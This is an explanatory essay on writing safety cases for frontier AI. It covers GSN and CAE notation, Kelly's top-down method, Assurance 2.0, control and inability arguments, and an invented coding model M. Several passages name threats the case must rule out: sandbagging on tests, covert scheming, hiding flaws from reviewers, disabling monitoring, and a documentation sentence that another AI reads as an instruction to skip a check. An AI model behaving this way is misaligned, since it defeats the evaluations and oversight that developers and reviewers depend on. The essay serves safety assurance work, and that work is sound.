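# Safety arguments for advanced AI: starting from a top claim, from doubts or from the available evidence

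## What a safety case is, and why advanced AI makes it hard to write

A safety case is a reasoned argument, built on evidence, for treating a system as safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and defence write one before a large decision, such as whether to build or license a plant, and a reviewer then looks for faults in the argument. Since 2024, some developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) have taken up the practice. A safety case is one type of *assurance case*, a broader term for arguments about any critical property, such as safety or security.

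Much of the writing on AI safety cases borrows its definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. In the version quoted by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the argument and its evidence have to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", and they concern the system's safety in one given application and environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone makes a convincing case that it is safe.

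The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), uses an industrial press as its running example. The statement at the top of the safety case is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant. The statement below it is that one hazard, operators trapping their hands in the drive machinery, is sufficiently controlled. Further down is the statement that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and an inspection report is at the bottom. Each of these statements is a *claim*, a sentence about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. The inspection report is *evidence*, a record of something that people observed, tested or analysed. The *argument* is the connected series of claims that leads from the evidence to the overall conclusion, which is the *top claim*.

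The two dominant notations for safety cases are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). In GSN, a case is a diagram in which claims, called goals, connect downward to supporting claims and finally to references to evidence. CAE uses much the same hierarchy, with a separate node for the reasoning that justifies each step. A diagram makes an argument easier to inspect, but as SCSC points out, drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

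### From nuclear plants to AI developers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened faith in that approach, since a company could comply with every rule without asking what might go wrong at its own site. After the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and the government accepted the recommendation. Operators then had more freedom to choose their methods, but they had to explain why those methods were enough.

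Early cases were mostly long prose documents, and reviewers had to annotate them to find the argument. Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the early 1990s, partly to address that problem, and CAE dates from about the same time. Safety cases have since spread widely, but it is less certain how well they work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, though there is little empirical evidence either way. They also report that critics think safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review.

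In 2024 AISI started a research programme on safety cases for AI. It planned to write "sketches", partial cases for models more advanced than any that existed, with guesses in place of the evidence. Two developers had already written the idea into their policies. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for its more capable models, and Google DeepMind planned a safety case to be tested by a red team, a group whose job is to break the safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) then set out a procedure for models with critical capabilities, in which a corporate governance body must review and approve the safety case before general release. The company has kept revising the surrounding policy, and published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026. Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all its deployed models.

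### What changes with a frontier model

A safety case for aircraft software can build on a specification. Engineers write down what each function must do and trace those requirements into the code. Nobody writes a comparable specification of how a frontier model works inside, because training produces its inner workings. Mathematical proof has been little help so far, and Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with the complexity of general-purpose neural networks.

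They also think that AI developers have made the problem worse for themselves. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test planes not crashing is only one part of the case. In their view, researchers writing about AI safety rely on the equivalent of that one part, starting at deployment and treating a model as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. They propose beginning the case before training, with choices about data and methods, and continuing it until the model goes out of service. This seems right but incomplete. A developer who kept material on dangerous pathogens out of the training data can cite that in a safety case. But a record of careful decisions doesn't show what the trained model can do, and for a frontier model that is harder to establish than how it was developed.

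The definition also requires a given application, and a general-purpose model has no single one. In Buhl and colleagues' example case, anyone with a free online account can access the model for open-ended use. The press case could list what operators do with a press, but no such list exists for a model that people use for tasks as different as drafting contracts and debugging network software.

Another difficulty is that some abilities are discovered only after training. Developers find out what a model can do by trying it, and what it can do can change without any change to the model itself, because users find better prompts or build better scaffolding (the surrounding software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). Buhl and colleagues include a buffer for this in their sketch. It covers one year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding, plus some further training,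 and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds it.

The remaining evidence is mostly behavioural, meaning that people give the model tasks and record what it does. Whether a good test result is strong evidence about behaviour outside the test is an open problem. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI, lists several more. Testers may fail to draw out the model's full ability, a future model might "sandbag" (deliberately do worse in a test than it could), and the right wording of the top claim is unsettled. The paper concludes that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. AISI adds that a search which finds no problem supports safety only if a separate argument shows that the search was good, for instance that the red team had the skill and the incentive to succeed.

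### Model M

An invented example makes the choices easier to compare. A developer has trained a general-purpose model, M, and wants to deploy it inside the company as a coding assistant for three months. M will read the company's code, write new code and run some of it. The top claim is: *three months of internal use of M will not cause severe harm.*

M's top claim is narrow on purpose. Google DeepMind published a safety case whose headline claim was that an AI model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it pursued goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), external reviewers objected that this claim was broader than the supporting argument, which covered only scheming (the covert pursuit of such goals) in one kind of internal deployment. They recommended stating the mechanism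 and scope in the claim. M's top claim specifies the model, the setting and the period but not the mechanism, so the case for M has to cover accidents and misuse by employees as well as scheming.

"Severe harm" still needs a definition. Buhl and colleagues give a precise one in their sketch, where risk becomes unacceptable once the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million per year. It is unclear whether behavioural tests could ever support a figure that small.

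The three-month limit needs some care too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar scenario, in which a fictional robotics company uses a frontier coding agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The timing problems it lists include growth in the agent's capability during the period the claim covers, and code that has already shipped in products. The second problem applies to M as well. A flaw that M introduces in week two may do its damage a year later, and the top claim covers that damage because it is about harm that the three months of *use* will cause and sets no date by which the harm must occur.

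The company has three kinds of evidence. In *capability tests*, its staff give M tasks that a harmful act would require, such as getting past access controls or hiding a flaw from a code reviewer, and push M to do as well as it can. In *behaviour tests*, they give M ordinary work that contains an opportunity to misbehave, such as a password left in a file, and watch whether M uses it. *Usage logs* come from a small pilot among the company's engineers. Suppose all three look reassuring.

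There is also one doubt, which is that M may be able to do more than the capability tests showed, perhaps because the testers wrote poor prompts or because M held back. The pilot logs don't resolve this doubt, because the engineers never asked M to do anything close to its limits.

### Three starting points and two questions

An author who starts from the top claim writes down "three months of internal use of M will not cause severe harm" and asks what would have to be true. The author splits the claim into smaller ones, perhaps that M cannot get past the access controls and that reviewers will catch dangerous code, and keeps splitting until evidence can support each claim directly. SCSC gives a six-step method for this and describes a common failure, in which the author finds partway down that the evidence for a low-level claim is missing or does not cover it. If no better evidence turns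 up, the author has to weaken that claim and then work back up, checking every claim that depended on it. For M, the claim about access controls might shrink to cover only the controls the testers tried.

Starting from doubts means first asking how the top claim could be false. The first doubt on the list is the one about the capability tests. Others are that an engineer might give M wider access than the plan allows, or that the monitoring might miss an incident. A specific doubt like this is called a *defeater*. The author then has to refute the defeaters one by one, and each refutation adds support for the top claim. Safety engineers work this way because a team building a case for its own system tends to notice what confirms it, and a list of doubts directs attention to what might count against it.

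The third author starts with the existing capability tests, behaviour tests and logs, and asks what each of them supports. The logs support a modest claim, that no engineer reported an incident of a certain kind during the pilot, and the author tries to combine several such claims into a larger argument. SCSC also describes this bottom-up method, and recommends it where people ran tests and analyses without planning to write a safety case, as is true of much AI evaluation. But SCSC thinks the method takes considerable skill and would leave it to people with experience of writing such arguments. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the view that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases.

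These three descriptions conflate two questions. The first is in what order the author writes the parts of the case. The second is about logical form, or how the premises support the top claim in the finished case.

Starting from the evidence determines only the order in which an author builds a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* allows an author to build the same kind of diagram from the top down or from the bottom up. The last two steps of SCSC's bottom-up method are to check the structure from the top down and to join it to a known top claim. So a case that someone discovered by reading M's logs can reach the reviewer as a tidy tree with the top claim at its head, and the reviewer may be unable to tell where the author began.

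The logical form of a safety case depends on its premises. In a positive case, the premises are favourable claims C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ, and the author argues that if all of them are true, the top claim T is true. In an eliminative case, the premises are refutations. The author lists the ways D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ in which T could be false, shows that none of them holds, and concludes that T is true because the list is complete. If each Cᵢ simply denies the matching Dᵢ, the two cases succeed or fail together, and both depend on a complete list. For example, the doubt "M may be able to do more than the tests showed" becomes the claim "the tests showed the full extent of M's abilities", and establishing the claim is as hard as refuting the doubt. The choice of form can still change which items people think to put on the list.

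Assurance 2.0, the method of the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, combines arguing from a top claim, from doubts and from the evidence. Readers can mistake it for a purely top-down method because its diagrams are trees of claims in the CAE style, or for a method of doubt because it uses the word "defeater". *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) keeps the tree, asks for a stricter assessment of the evidence at its base, and requires a systematic search for defeaters. The later *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explicitly supports eliminative argument within the larger case, and requires the case's author to refute each remaining defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk. Barrett and colleagues used the method in this mixed way for their robotics company, giving both a positive and a negative account of the case.

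The worked example in Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper starts with evidence rather than a top claim. From a report of random tests on a system of the kind found in nuclear plants, an analyst draws a claim about how rarely the system will fail when called upon. Almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if failures are ignored, so the analyst narrows the claim to that many successes in a row with no other failures. A colleague might then ask how anyone knows that the testers judged the results correctly. Partway through the example, the answers to such doubts appear as positive claims in a tree beneath a top claim about reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby then add a probabilistic model to quantify the remaining uncertainty, which raises new doubts, such as whether experts can supply valid probabilities for it. Those doubts are still open in the last diagram, which also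 has a placeholder for doubts nobody has thought of yet.

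## Starting from a top claim and splitting it into smaller claims

People who use GSN commonly work from the top down. SCSC's six-step method for this comes largely from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at the University of York.

### Kelly's six steps

The author begins by stating the top claim. SCSC warns against starting with a claim that is too low-level. If the top claim for the industrial press were "interlocks fitted to machinery", a reader would learn what the company had installed but would see no argument that the risk is now low enough.

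The second step is to state the context, which is whatever a reader needs to know before judging the claim. For the press, the author attaches the design, the operating procedure and a description of the plant, but leaves "acceptably safe" undefined because the rest of the argument will define it. Leaving "severe harm" undefined would be a poor choice for Model M, because a reviewer who didn't know what counted as severe harm couldn't tell how much argument was enough.

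Next the author chooses a strategy, a way to replace the claim with others that are easier to support. One strategy is to divide the system into parts and claim that each is safe. Another is to restate a general claim as a specific one, so that "the plant has defence in depth" becomes "three independent protection systems are in place". For the press, the author argues that every identified hazard has been addressed and that the press meets all applicable safety standards.

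In the fourth step, the author supplies the context that the strategy needs. For example, an argument through "all identified hazards" needs the list of hazards. The author also records any assumptions behind the strategy. In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. In the fifth step, the author writes out the new claims, one for each hazard and one for each standard, and repeats the process for each claim.

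The sixth step is to stop splitting a claim once it is basic enough for evidence to support it directly. Branches reach this point at different depths. An inspection report is enough to support the claim about the safety cage, but the neighbouring claim, that the press halts if someone tampers with the cage, needs more argument.

In the same standard's bottom-up method, the author instead writes a claim above each item of evidence, stating what that item shows, for instance that a hazardous failure occurs once in 100,000 hours according to a fault analysis. The author then looks for a higher claim that several of these support together. SCSC notes that the author seldom has any choice about how to split the higher claim, because the evidence has already determined the smaller claims. Working back down from the higher claim, the author may then find that something is missing, such as proof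 that the analysts were competent.

### When the smaller claims imply the larger one

SCSC compares a strategy to the note that a mathematician writes between two lines of working, such as "divide both sides by y". That step is valid only if *y* is not zero, a condition that doesn't appear in the working. Splits in safety cases often depend on unstated conditions too.

Write P for the parent claim, C₁ to Cₙ for the smaller claims and S for the *side claim*, the extra claim that makes the split valid. The intended form is

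(C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ and S) implies P.

A step is *deductive* if P must be true whenever all the claims on the left are true. If those claims only make P more likely, the step is suggestive. The term for such steps in the literature is "inductive", which Bloomfield and Rushby regret because the word has several other meanings in mathematics and logic.

One example is a claim that a company tested its software soundly. The smaller claims are that the company had a reliable way of judging test results, that it followed a sound procedure, and that it tested the actual software. Even if all three are true, the testing could be unsound for some other reason. The step from these claims to the larger one becomes deductive when the author adds the side claim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the tests. That side claim needs its own evidence, much as a list of hazards does.

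When the author splits a claim over a list, the side claim must establish that the list is complete, which is hard for a model with open-ended abilities. It must also establish that whatever is true of each item is true of the whole. This second requirement is easy to overlook, but it isn't always met. For example, every crate in a load can be under a crane's weight limit while the full load is over it.

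In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues use a hypothetical insulin pump to show that even a split that looks complete by definition can go wrong. They divide mealtime infusions into those that the patient commanded and those that the patient did not. But some pumps accept instructions over Bluetooth, and if the definition of "commanded" doesn't settle how to classify an attacker's instruction, whoever writes the argument may deal with it under neither heading. Hawkins and colleagues also report that suggestive steps typically dominate safety cases.

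Under Assurance 2.0, steps should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a deductive step has to reject one of its premises, so the discussion can focus on that premise. If the premises only suggest the conclusion, a reviewer can accept every claim in the diagram and still reject the conclusion, without being able to identify a specific fault. Bloomfield and Rushby accept such suggestive steps in early drafts, but propose marking each one with a side claim that reads "something missing here", as a reminder that this claim still needs support.

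Even if every step is deductive, the conclusion is only plausible, because the premises are only plausible. An author can also make any step deductive by adding the side claim "if the smaller claims are true, the parent is true", but the whole difficulty then lies in whether that side claim is true. Adding it still helps, because a reviewer can question an assumption that is written down.

### The five kinds of step in Assurance 2.0

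Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of argument step. The examples below, including their figures, are invented for M.

| Step | What the author does | Example | What the side claim must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "No severe harm" becomes "no deaths, and no loss above $100 million" | The precise version captures what the company meant |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about something equivalent | M cannot get past the access controls on the company network, because it cannot get past those on a test copy | The copy matches the network in every way that matters |
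| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | M's commands, its code and its advice will each cause no severe harm | The parts cover everything and do no harm in combination |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | M puts a dangerous flaw in 1 change in 10,000 and reviewers miss 1 flaw in 50, so 1 change in 500,000 carries a flaw past review | Reviewers miss M's dangerous flaws at the rate measured in the trial |
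| Evidence incorporation | States what an item of evidence is | M failed all 40 access-control tasks | The test report is accurate |

Getting from evidence to a useful claim takes two of these steps. The test report first supports "M failed all 40 tasks", which Bloomfield and Rushby call a measured claim and which describes only the test. A substitution step must then connect this to the claim the company needs, "M cannot get past the access controls". The doubt that M may be able to do more than the tests showed belongs to this second step. A diagram that puts the test report directly under the useful claim omits the step, so it has no place to record that doubt.

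### How authors have split cases for frontier AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the claim that a developer's AI systems, together with the software and people around them, "won't cause a catastrophe". It first splits this claim by outcome, for example into a claim that the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) will not leave the server and a claim that the systems will not develop weapons of mass destruction. The developer then justifies assumptions about the setting and divides the deployment into subsystems, such as one AI agent and the classifier that monitors it. Next, the developer argues that each subsystem is unlikely to cause the outcome alone, and finally that subsystems are unlikely to cause it by interacting.

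For the claims about subsystems, they describe four categories of argument:

- **Inability.** The system could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A red team lists strategies for causing it and designs proxy tasks, which a system would have to manage in order to carry out those strategies. The developer then shows that the system fails the tasks even after extra training meant to help it succeed.
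- **Control.** The system might cause the outcome if it were unrestricted, but existing measures prevent it. The red team assumes that the system or its users are trying as hard as they can, and tests whether they could evade the measures.
- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause the outcome but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. The developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use, and that the system is not waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.
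- **Deference.** AI advisers judge the system to be safe, and their judgement is at least as credible as that of human decision-makers. The developer has to show first that the advisers are trustworthy.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. They rate sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful systems, and none receives the top rating on all three.

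The four categories are alternative ways to support a claim, not a decomposition of the top claim in the sense defined above. A developer has to rule out every catastrophic outcome, so the claims about outcomes are joined by "and". For a single outcome, a strong inability argument or a strong control argument could be enough, so the categories are joined by "or". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit in a GSN version of the argument. It goes through the model's capabilities one by one and argues that each either cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or has its risk reduced by controls. It counts trustworthy behaviour and AI advisers as controls.

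That GSN argument is one module of the much broader BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. The top module is about ethics and claims that benefits, remaining risks and limits on human autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. Below it are arguments about each system that contains an AI model, such as a vehicle, and below those are arguments about the models themselves, with separate modules for purpose-specific and general-purpose ones. Habli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model does not produce harm on its own, so an author also has to describe the people and systems that could turn its abilities into harm. For M, that would include the company's code review and the pressure on engineers to skip it. Because the split is so broad, a company that wanted to answer one question about M would have to write several other arguments as well.

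Feakins and colleagues begin their GSN example with the claim that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They split this claim by hazardous event and give two examples: the model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. They then split each event into controls during development, during deployment and after deployment, reflecting their view that a safety case should cover a system's whole life. The two events are examples from a longer list, so the top claim doesn't yet follow. By their own definitions, a dangerous capability also looks more like a hazard (a potential source of harm) than a hazardous event. This matters when looking for controls, because removing a capability and preventing someone from using it require different evidence.

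A template that Arthur Goemans and colleagues published in 2024 applies the inability argument to cyberattacks. They split the main claim by risk model, where each risk model is a particular way an AI model could help an attacker. They then derive proxy tasks from each risk model and connect the tasks to test results. Feakins and colleagues object that the template links the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly to evidence, without an argument explaining how the evidence supports it. They say that giving this explanation is a core purpose of the notation.

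This is too strict as a rule about notation. SCSC allows a direct link from a claim to evidence, and every finished branch has to end in one. Feakins and colleagues themselves put evidence directly under the goals for each life-cycle stage. The better objection is that the gap between the claim and the evidence is too large. SCSC gives the example of an author who supports "the plant meets the requirement for defence in depth" by citing the plant's design, and recommends adding intermediate claims so that the reader can see the connection. No set of test results can directly support a claim as large as "no risk" of a novel cyberattack. The author would need at least one claim about what the model did in the tests and another about what that implies for real attacks.

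### A split for M

Suppose the company fixes the context for M's top claim as one version of M, a named group of engineers and the definition of severe harm in the table. The author could then split the claim by how M's output reaches the rest of the world:

- C₁: commands that M runs will not cause severe harm.
- C₂: code that M writes will not cause severe harm.
- C₃: text that M writes for employees will not cause severe harm.

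The side claim is that M has no other way to affect anything. The company can support this claim with the design of its network, which is easier than showing that a list of dangers is complete.

The step still isn't deductive. M might write a script that is harmless unless someone runs it with administrator rights, and then advise an engineer to run it that way. Neither output would cause harm alone, so someone could defend all three claims even though the top claim was false. The author can repair the split by making each claim cover every severe harm in which that kind of output plays *any part*. Any severe harm from M then falls under at least one of the three claims, so the three claims and the side claim together imply the top claim. But C₂ now covers M's code in combination with everything else M does, which makes it harder to support. Clymer and colleagues deal with a similar problem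 by assessing interactions between subsystems separately.

The author can split C₁ again. M either stays within its access controls or gets past them, so the author needs one claim that M cannot get past them and another that nothing M does within them will contribute to severe harm. The capability tests are relevant to the first claim, provided that the test controls match the real ones and the testers drew out M's full ability. They don't help with the second, which needs an analysis of what M's permissions allow, such as whether its account can delete backups.

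The behaviour tests record what M chose to do, so they don't show that M is unable to get past the controls. They could support a separate trustworthiness argument that M would not try. For C₂, the company has some evidence from the tests in which M tried to hide flaws from reviewers. It has almost no evidence for C₃, because its tests didn't examine what a malicious employee could get from M and the pilot logs come from engineers doing ordinary work.

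### For and against working from the top

As the gap under C₃ shows, a practical advantage of this method is that the author finds out what evidence the case needs before anyone collects it. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite with a neural network that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, and the engineers derived requirements from it. For example, the service must identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest, and locate a fire to within 200 metres. The testers then know what to measure and what counts as failure. By contrast, an author who starts from finished tests can choose a claim to fit the results.

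The method also makes a case traceable, meaning a reader can follow a danger down to a design decision and back. Habli and colleagues describe a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, where a sudden change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug can injure the patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers added a training penalty for such changes, adjusted the model's inputs and retrained it, and the figure fell to 8%. For M, a reader could probably trace a claim about access controls only as far as the test results, since nobody can point to the part of the network that makes the claim true.

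Splitting the top claim lets auditors examine one step at a time and ask whether its premises imply its conclusion. This kind of review works less well as a case grows. Hawkins and colleagues describe safety case writers adding material "just in case" until the argument is rambling and reviewers overlook its weaknesses. They propose keeping the argument about hazards separate from a *confidence argument*, which gives the reasons for trusting each inference, piece of context and item of evidence. They concede that for a large case it may be impractical to write a confidence argument for every step.

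A more serious problem is that the first split influences what the author thinks of afterwards. In the case for M, C₂ is about code, and an author working on it will probably think about flaws and whether reviewers catch them. Code that works as requested could also contribute to severe harm, for example by speeding up the training of a more dangerous model. The wording of C₂ covers that possibility, so the logic is sound, but the author may never consider it. An author who split the top claim by what the engineers use M *for* would have seen it at once. The finished diagram doesn't show the splits that the author rejected or never tried.

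Clymer and colleagues cite a related criticism by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that safety arguments often omit important threats and evaluators may not notice. They recommend that outside experts write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for evaluators to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that industry authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases intended them to replace safety cases. Feakins and colleagues don't explain why the authorities rejected the idea, so it is hard to tell whether the reasons apply to AI. A second team that chose its own first split might find what the first team's split hid.

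Authors also tend to look for confirmation, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a "natural hazard" of assurance cases. Kelly's third step may encourage this, because an author choosing a strategy asks what reasons there are to say the claim is true and what would convince the reader, but not what would make the claim false. SCSC does recommend critical evaluation during writing, though not as one of the six steps. Insisting on deductive steps helps somewhat, because the author has to write down a side claim that a critic can attack. But until a critic reviews the argument, the side claim is usually judged by the author, who has a stake in it being true.

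## Whether a list of claims can be complete when abilities are open-ended

For a frontier model, the side claim that gives an author the most trouble is that a list is complete. Let R be the set of all routes by which three months' use of M could cause severe harm, and let L be the routes that the author has written down. Call a route closed if something reliably stops it from ending in severe harm. The evidence can show that

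every route in L is closed,

but the top claim requires that

every route in R is closed.

The second statement follows from the first if L contains everything in R. The *completeness side claim* is that it does, meaning there are no other routes.

Suppose the company lists nine routes:

1. M gets past the access controls.
2. M deletes data that it has permission to change.
3. M sends confidential files out of the company.
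4. M writes a dangerous flaw by mistake, and reviewers miss it.
5. M deliberately hides a flaw from reviewers.
6. M installs a compromised software package.
7. M gives an engineer dangerous advice, and the engineer follows it.
8. An employee uses M to build a cyberweapon.
9. M disables the monitoring, and an incident grows unnoticed.

Suppose also that the company closes all nine routes, but there is a tenth. M adds a sentence to a project's documentation saying that a slow safety check is unnecessary. The sentence is wrong, and a human reader would probably query it. But the company's release tool runs on another AI model, which reads the documentation, treats the sentence as an instruction and skips the check. A fault that a human engineer wrote then reaches customers and costs them more than $100 million. The top claim is false even though all nine claims are true. Further tests of the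 nine routes wouldn't have helped, because each test covers only one of those routes.

The earlier split of M's output into commands, code and text for employees also doesn't cover the sentence in the documentation, so the side claim that M has no other way to affect anything was false too.

An engineer checking the industrial press for hazards searches parts and procedures that a designer has fixed. For M, R depends on what M can do, what people ask it to do and what the company connects it to. Each of these can grow during the three months, so the side claim has to cover a set that can grow too.

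### Four lists that can be incomplete

A list of claims can miss a route to harm because the author overlooked a hazard, an ability of the model, a use or setting, or an interaction. Different evidence is relevant to each of these oversights.

Developers mostly find hazards by asking experts. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that frontier developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but describe no systematic method. In one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer promises periodic threat modelling to anticipate new catastrophic risks. The evaluation also recommends that developers publish the risk models they chose not to prioritise. Without these, a reviewer can't tell whether the developer considered a missing hazard and dropped it or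 never thought of it.

An easy way to check the list for gaps is to compare it with one that other people wrote for another purpose. Barrett and colleagues compared their robotics company's safety case with official UK guidance on employees who turn against their employer. The case barely covered leaks of commercial secrets, and it left out the possibility that the AI might influence employees for the worse or help an outsider get into company systems. Barrett and colleagues had assigned misuse to a separate safety case, and they concede that in a real project this choice of scope might have been a mistake.

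The main evidence for the list of *abilities* is capability tests, along with knowledge of what the developer trained the model to do. Tests can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one.

Usage logs, interviews and access records provide evidence about the list of *uses and settings*. Logs cover only what people have done so far, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, warn that people adapt to a system and use it in "off-label or imaginative ways". Access records are more useful for anticipating future uses, because they show who could use M and on what, whether or not anyone has done so yet.

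The list of *interactions* omitted the tenth route. Habli and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier models typically examine capabilities in isolation from any particular deployment. The relevant evidence here is system diagrams and tests of the whole arrangement. The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten components, counting people, tools and models together, form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a company could test every component of M's setting thoroughly and still have tried very few of the groups.

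### In what sense new abilities emerge

Much of the worry about the list of abilities comes from reports that new ones "emerge" in large models. The word has at least two senses. Wei and colleagues (2022), quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have directly predicted it. Other researchers, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), call an ability emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. An ability might be emergent in only the second sense if a developer never trained for it but could predict it because it improved steadily from one model to the next.

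People outside a company can find it hard to tell whether an ability is emergent even in the weaker sense. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to. AISI described the model as a step up in a field where performance was already rising quickly. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train it on security tasks, and the skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) raises the suspicion that they came instead from explicit reinforcement learning, which rewards success. M's developer knows what it trained M for and can list those abilities, but it has to search for any others.

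Researchers also dispute whether abilities really appear abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the reported jumps come from the metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how this can happen. Let a model's underlying score z rise smoothly with its scale s:

z = a log s + b.

If a benchmark records a pass whenever z is above a threshold τ, its result jumps from 0 to 1 at τ even though z changed gradually. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence that accuracy jumps while the probability a model gives to the correct text follows a smooth, predictable curve.

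Tasks with many steps behave in a similar way. If M completes each of ten independent steps with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰. The chance of completing the task rises from 0.6% to 11% when p rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and to 60% when p reaches 0.95.

More recent evidence supports the view that the metric explains some of the jumps but not all of them, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude after surveying the dispute in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous measures, in a model's error on individual examples, and inside models during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, which a pass mark can't explain. *Why are LLMs'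 abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that abilities appear once a model's error in predicting its training text falls to a threshold, and that the effect remains with continuous metrics. It also reports the contrary view of Lu and colleagues, who attribute the apparent new abilities to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt).

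Smooth overall progress doesn't rule out abrupt changes either. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a network learns many separate units of ability, each possibly quite suddenly. Some units appear in the training data more often than others, so the network learns them at different times and its total error still falls smoothly.

For a safety case, the metric explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because many severe harms are themselves pass or fail. A ten-step attack on a network, for example, succeeds only if it reaches its target. If its chance of success rises from 11% to 60%, the victim faces the same added risk whether or not the individual steps improved gradually. Gradual improvement is useful as a warning only if someone was measuring those steps.

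Forecasts have the same limitation, because somebody must first name the ability or behaviour to be forecast. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best benchmark scores attainable with a given amount of training computation. When they fitted the estimates to older models and checked them against newer ones, the error stayed below 2% on four of six tasks, though the limit for mathematics kept moving up. Barez and colleagues report two other methods. One uses small models to predict whether an ability will have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The other uses a small sample of queries to predict rare harmful behaviour across up to a thousand times as many. These methods can help M's developer judge when something on its list will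 arrive, but they don't identify what the list lacks. So even if the sceptics about abrupt emergence were entirely right, the completeness side claim would still need its own support.

### Why a logical partition does not solve the problem

An author can easily complete any list by adding the entry "any other route". More generally, a split between routes that have some property and routes that lack it is complete as a matter of logic. Such a split is called a *partition*. The list of nine routes is an *enumeration*, which is complete only if there is no tenth route.

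The partition moves the difficulty into the "any other route" branch, where the claim is that every unlisted route is closed. The author still has to support this claim without knowing what the routes are. It is slightly weaker than the completeness side claim, because it allows unlisted routes to exist as long as something closes them. This difference is useful because a single barrier can close many routes that nobody has thought of. For example, if M's network has no connection to the outside world, every route that needs one is closed.

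So the value of a partition depends on whether one argument can cover all of not-A. If the company splits severe harms into those involving cyberattacks and all others, it has no general argument for the others, which could include almost anything. Splitting them by whether M's output leaves an isolated test network works better. The network contains nothing valuable to damage, so the company can deal with harms inside it in a few lines and concentrate on harms from output that leaves it.

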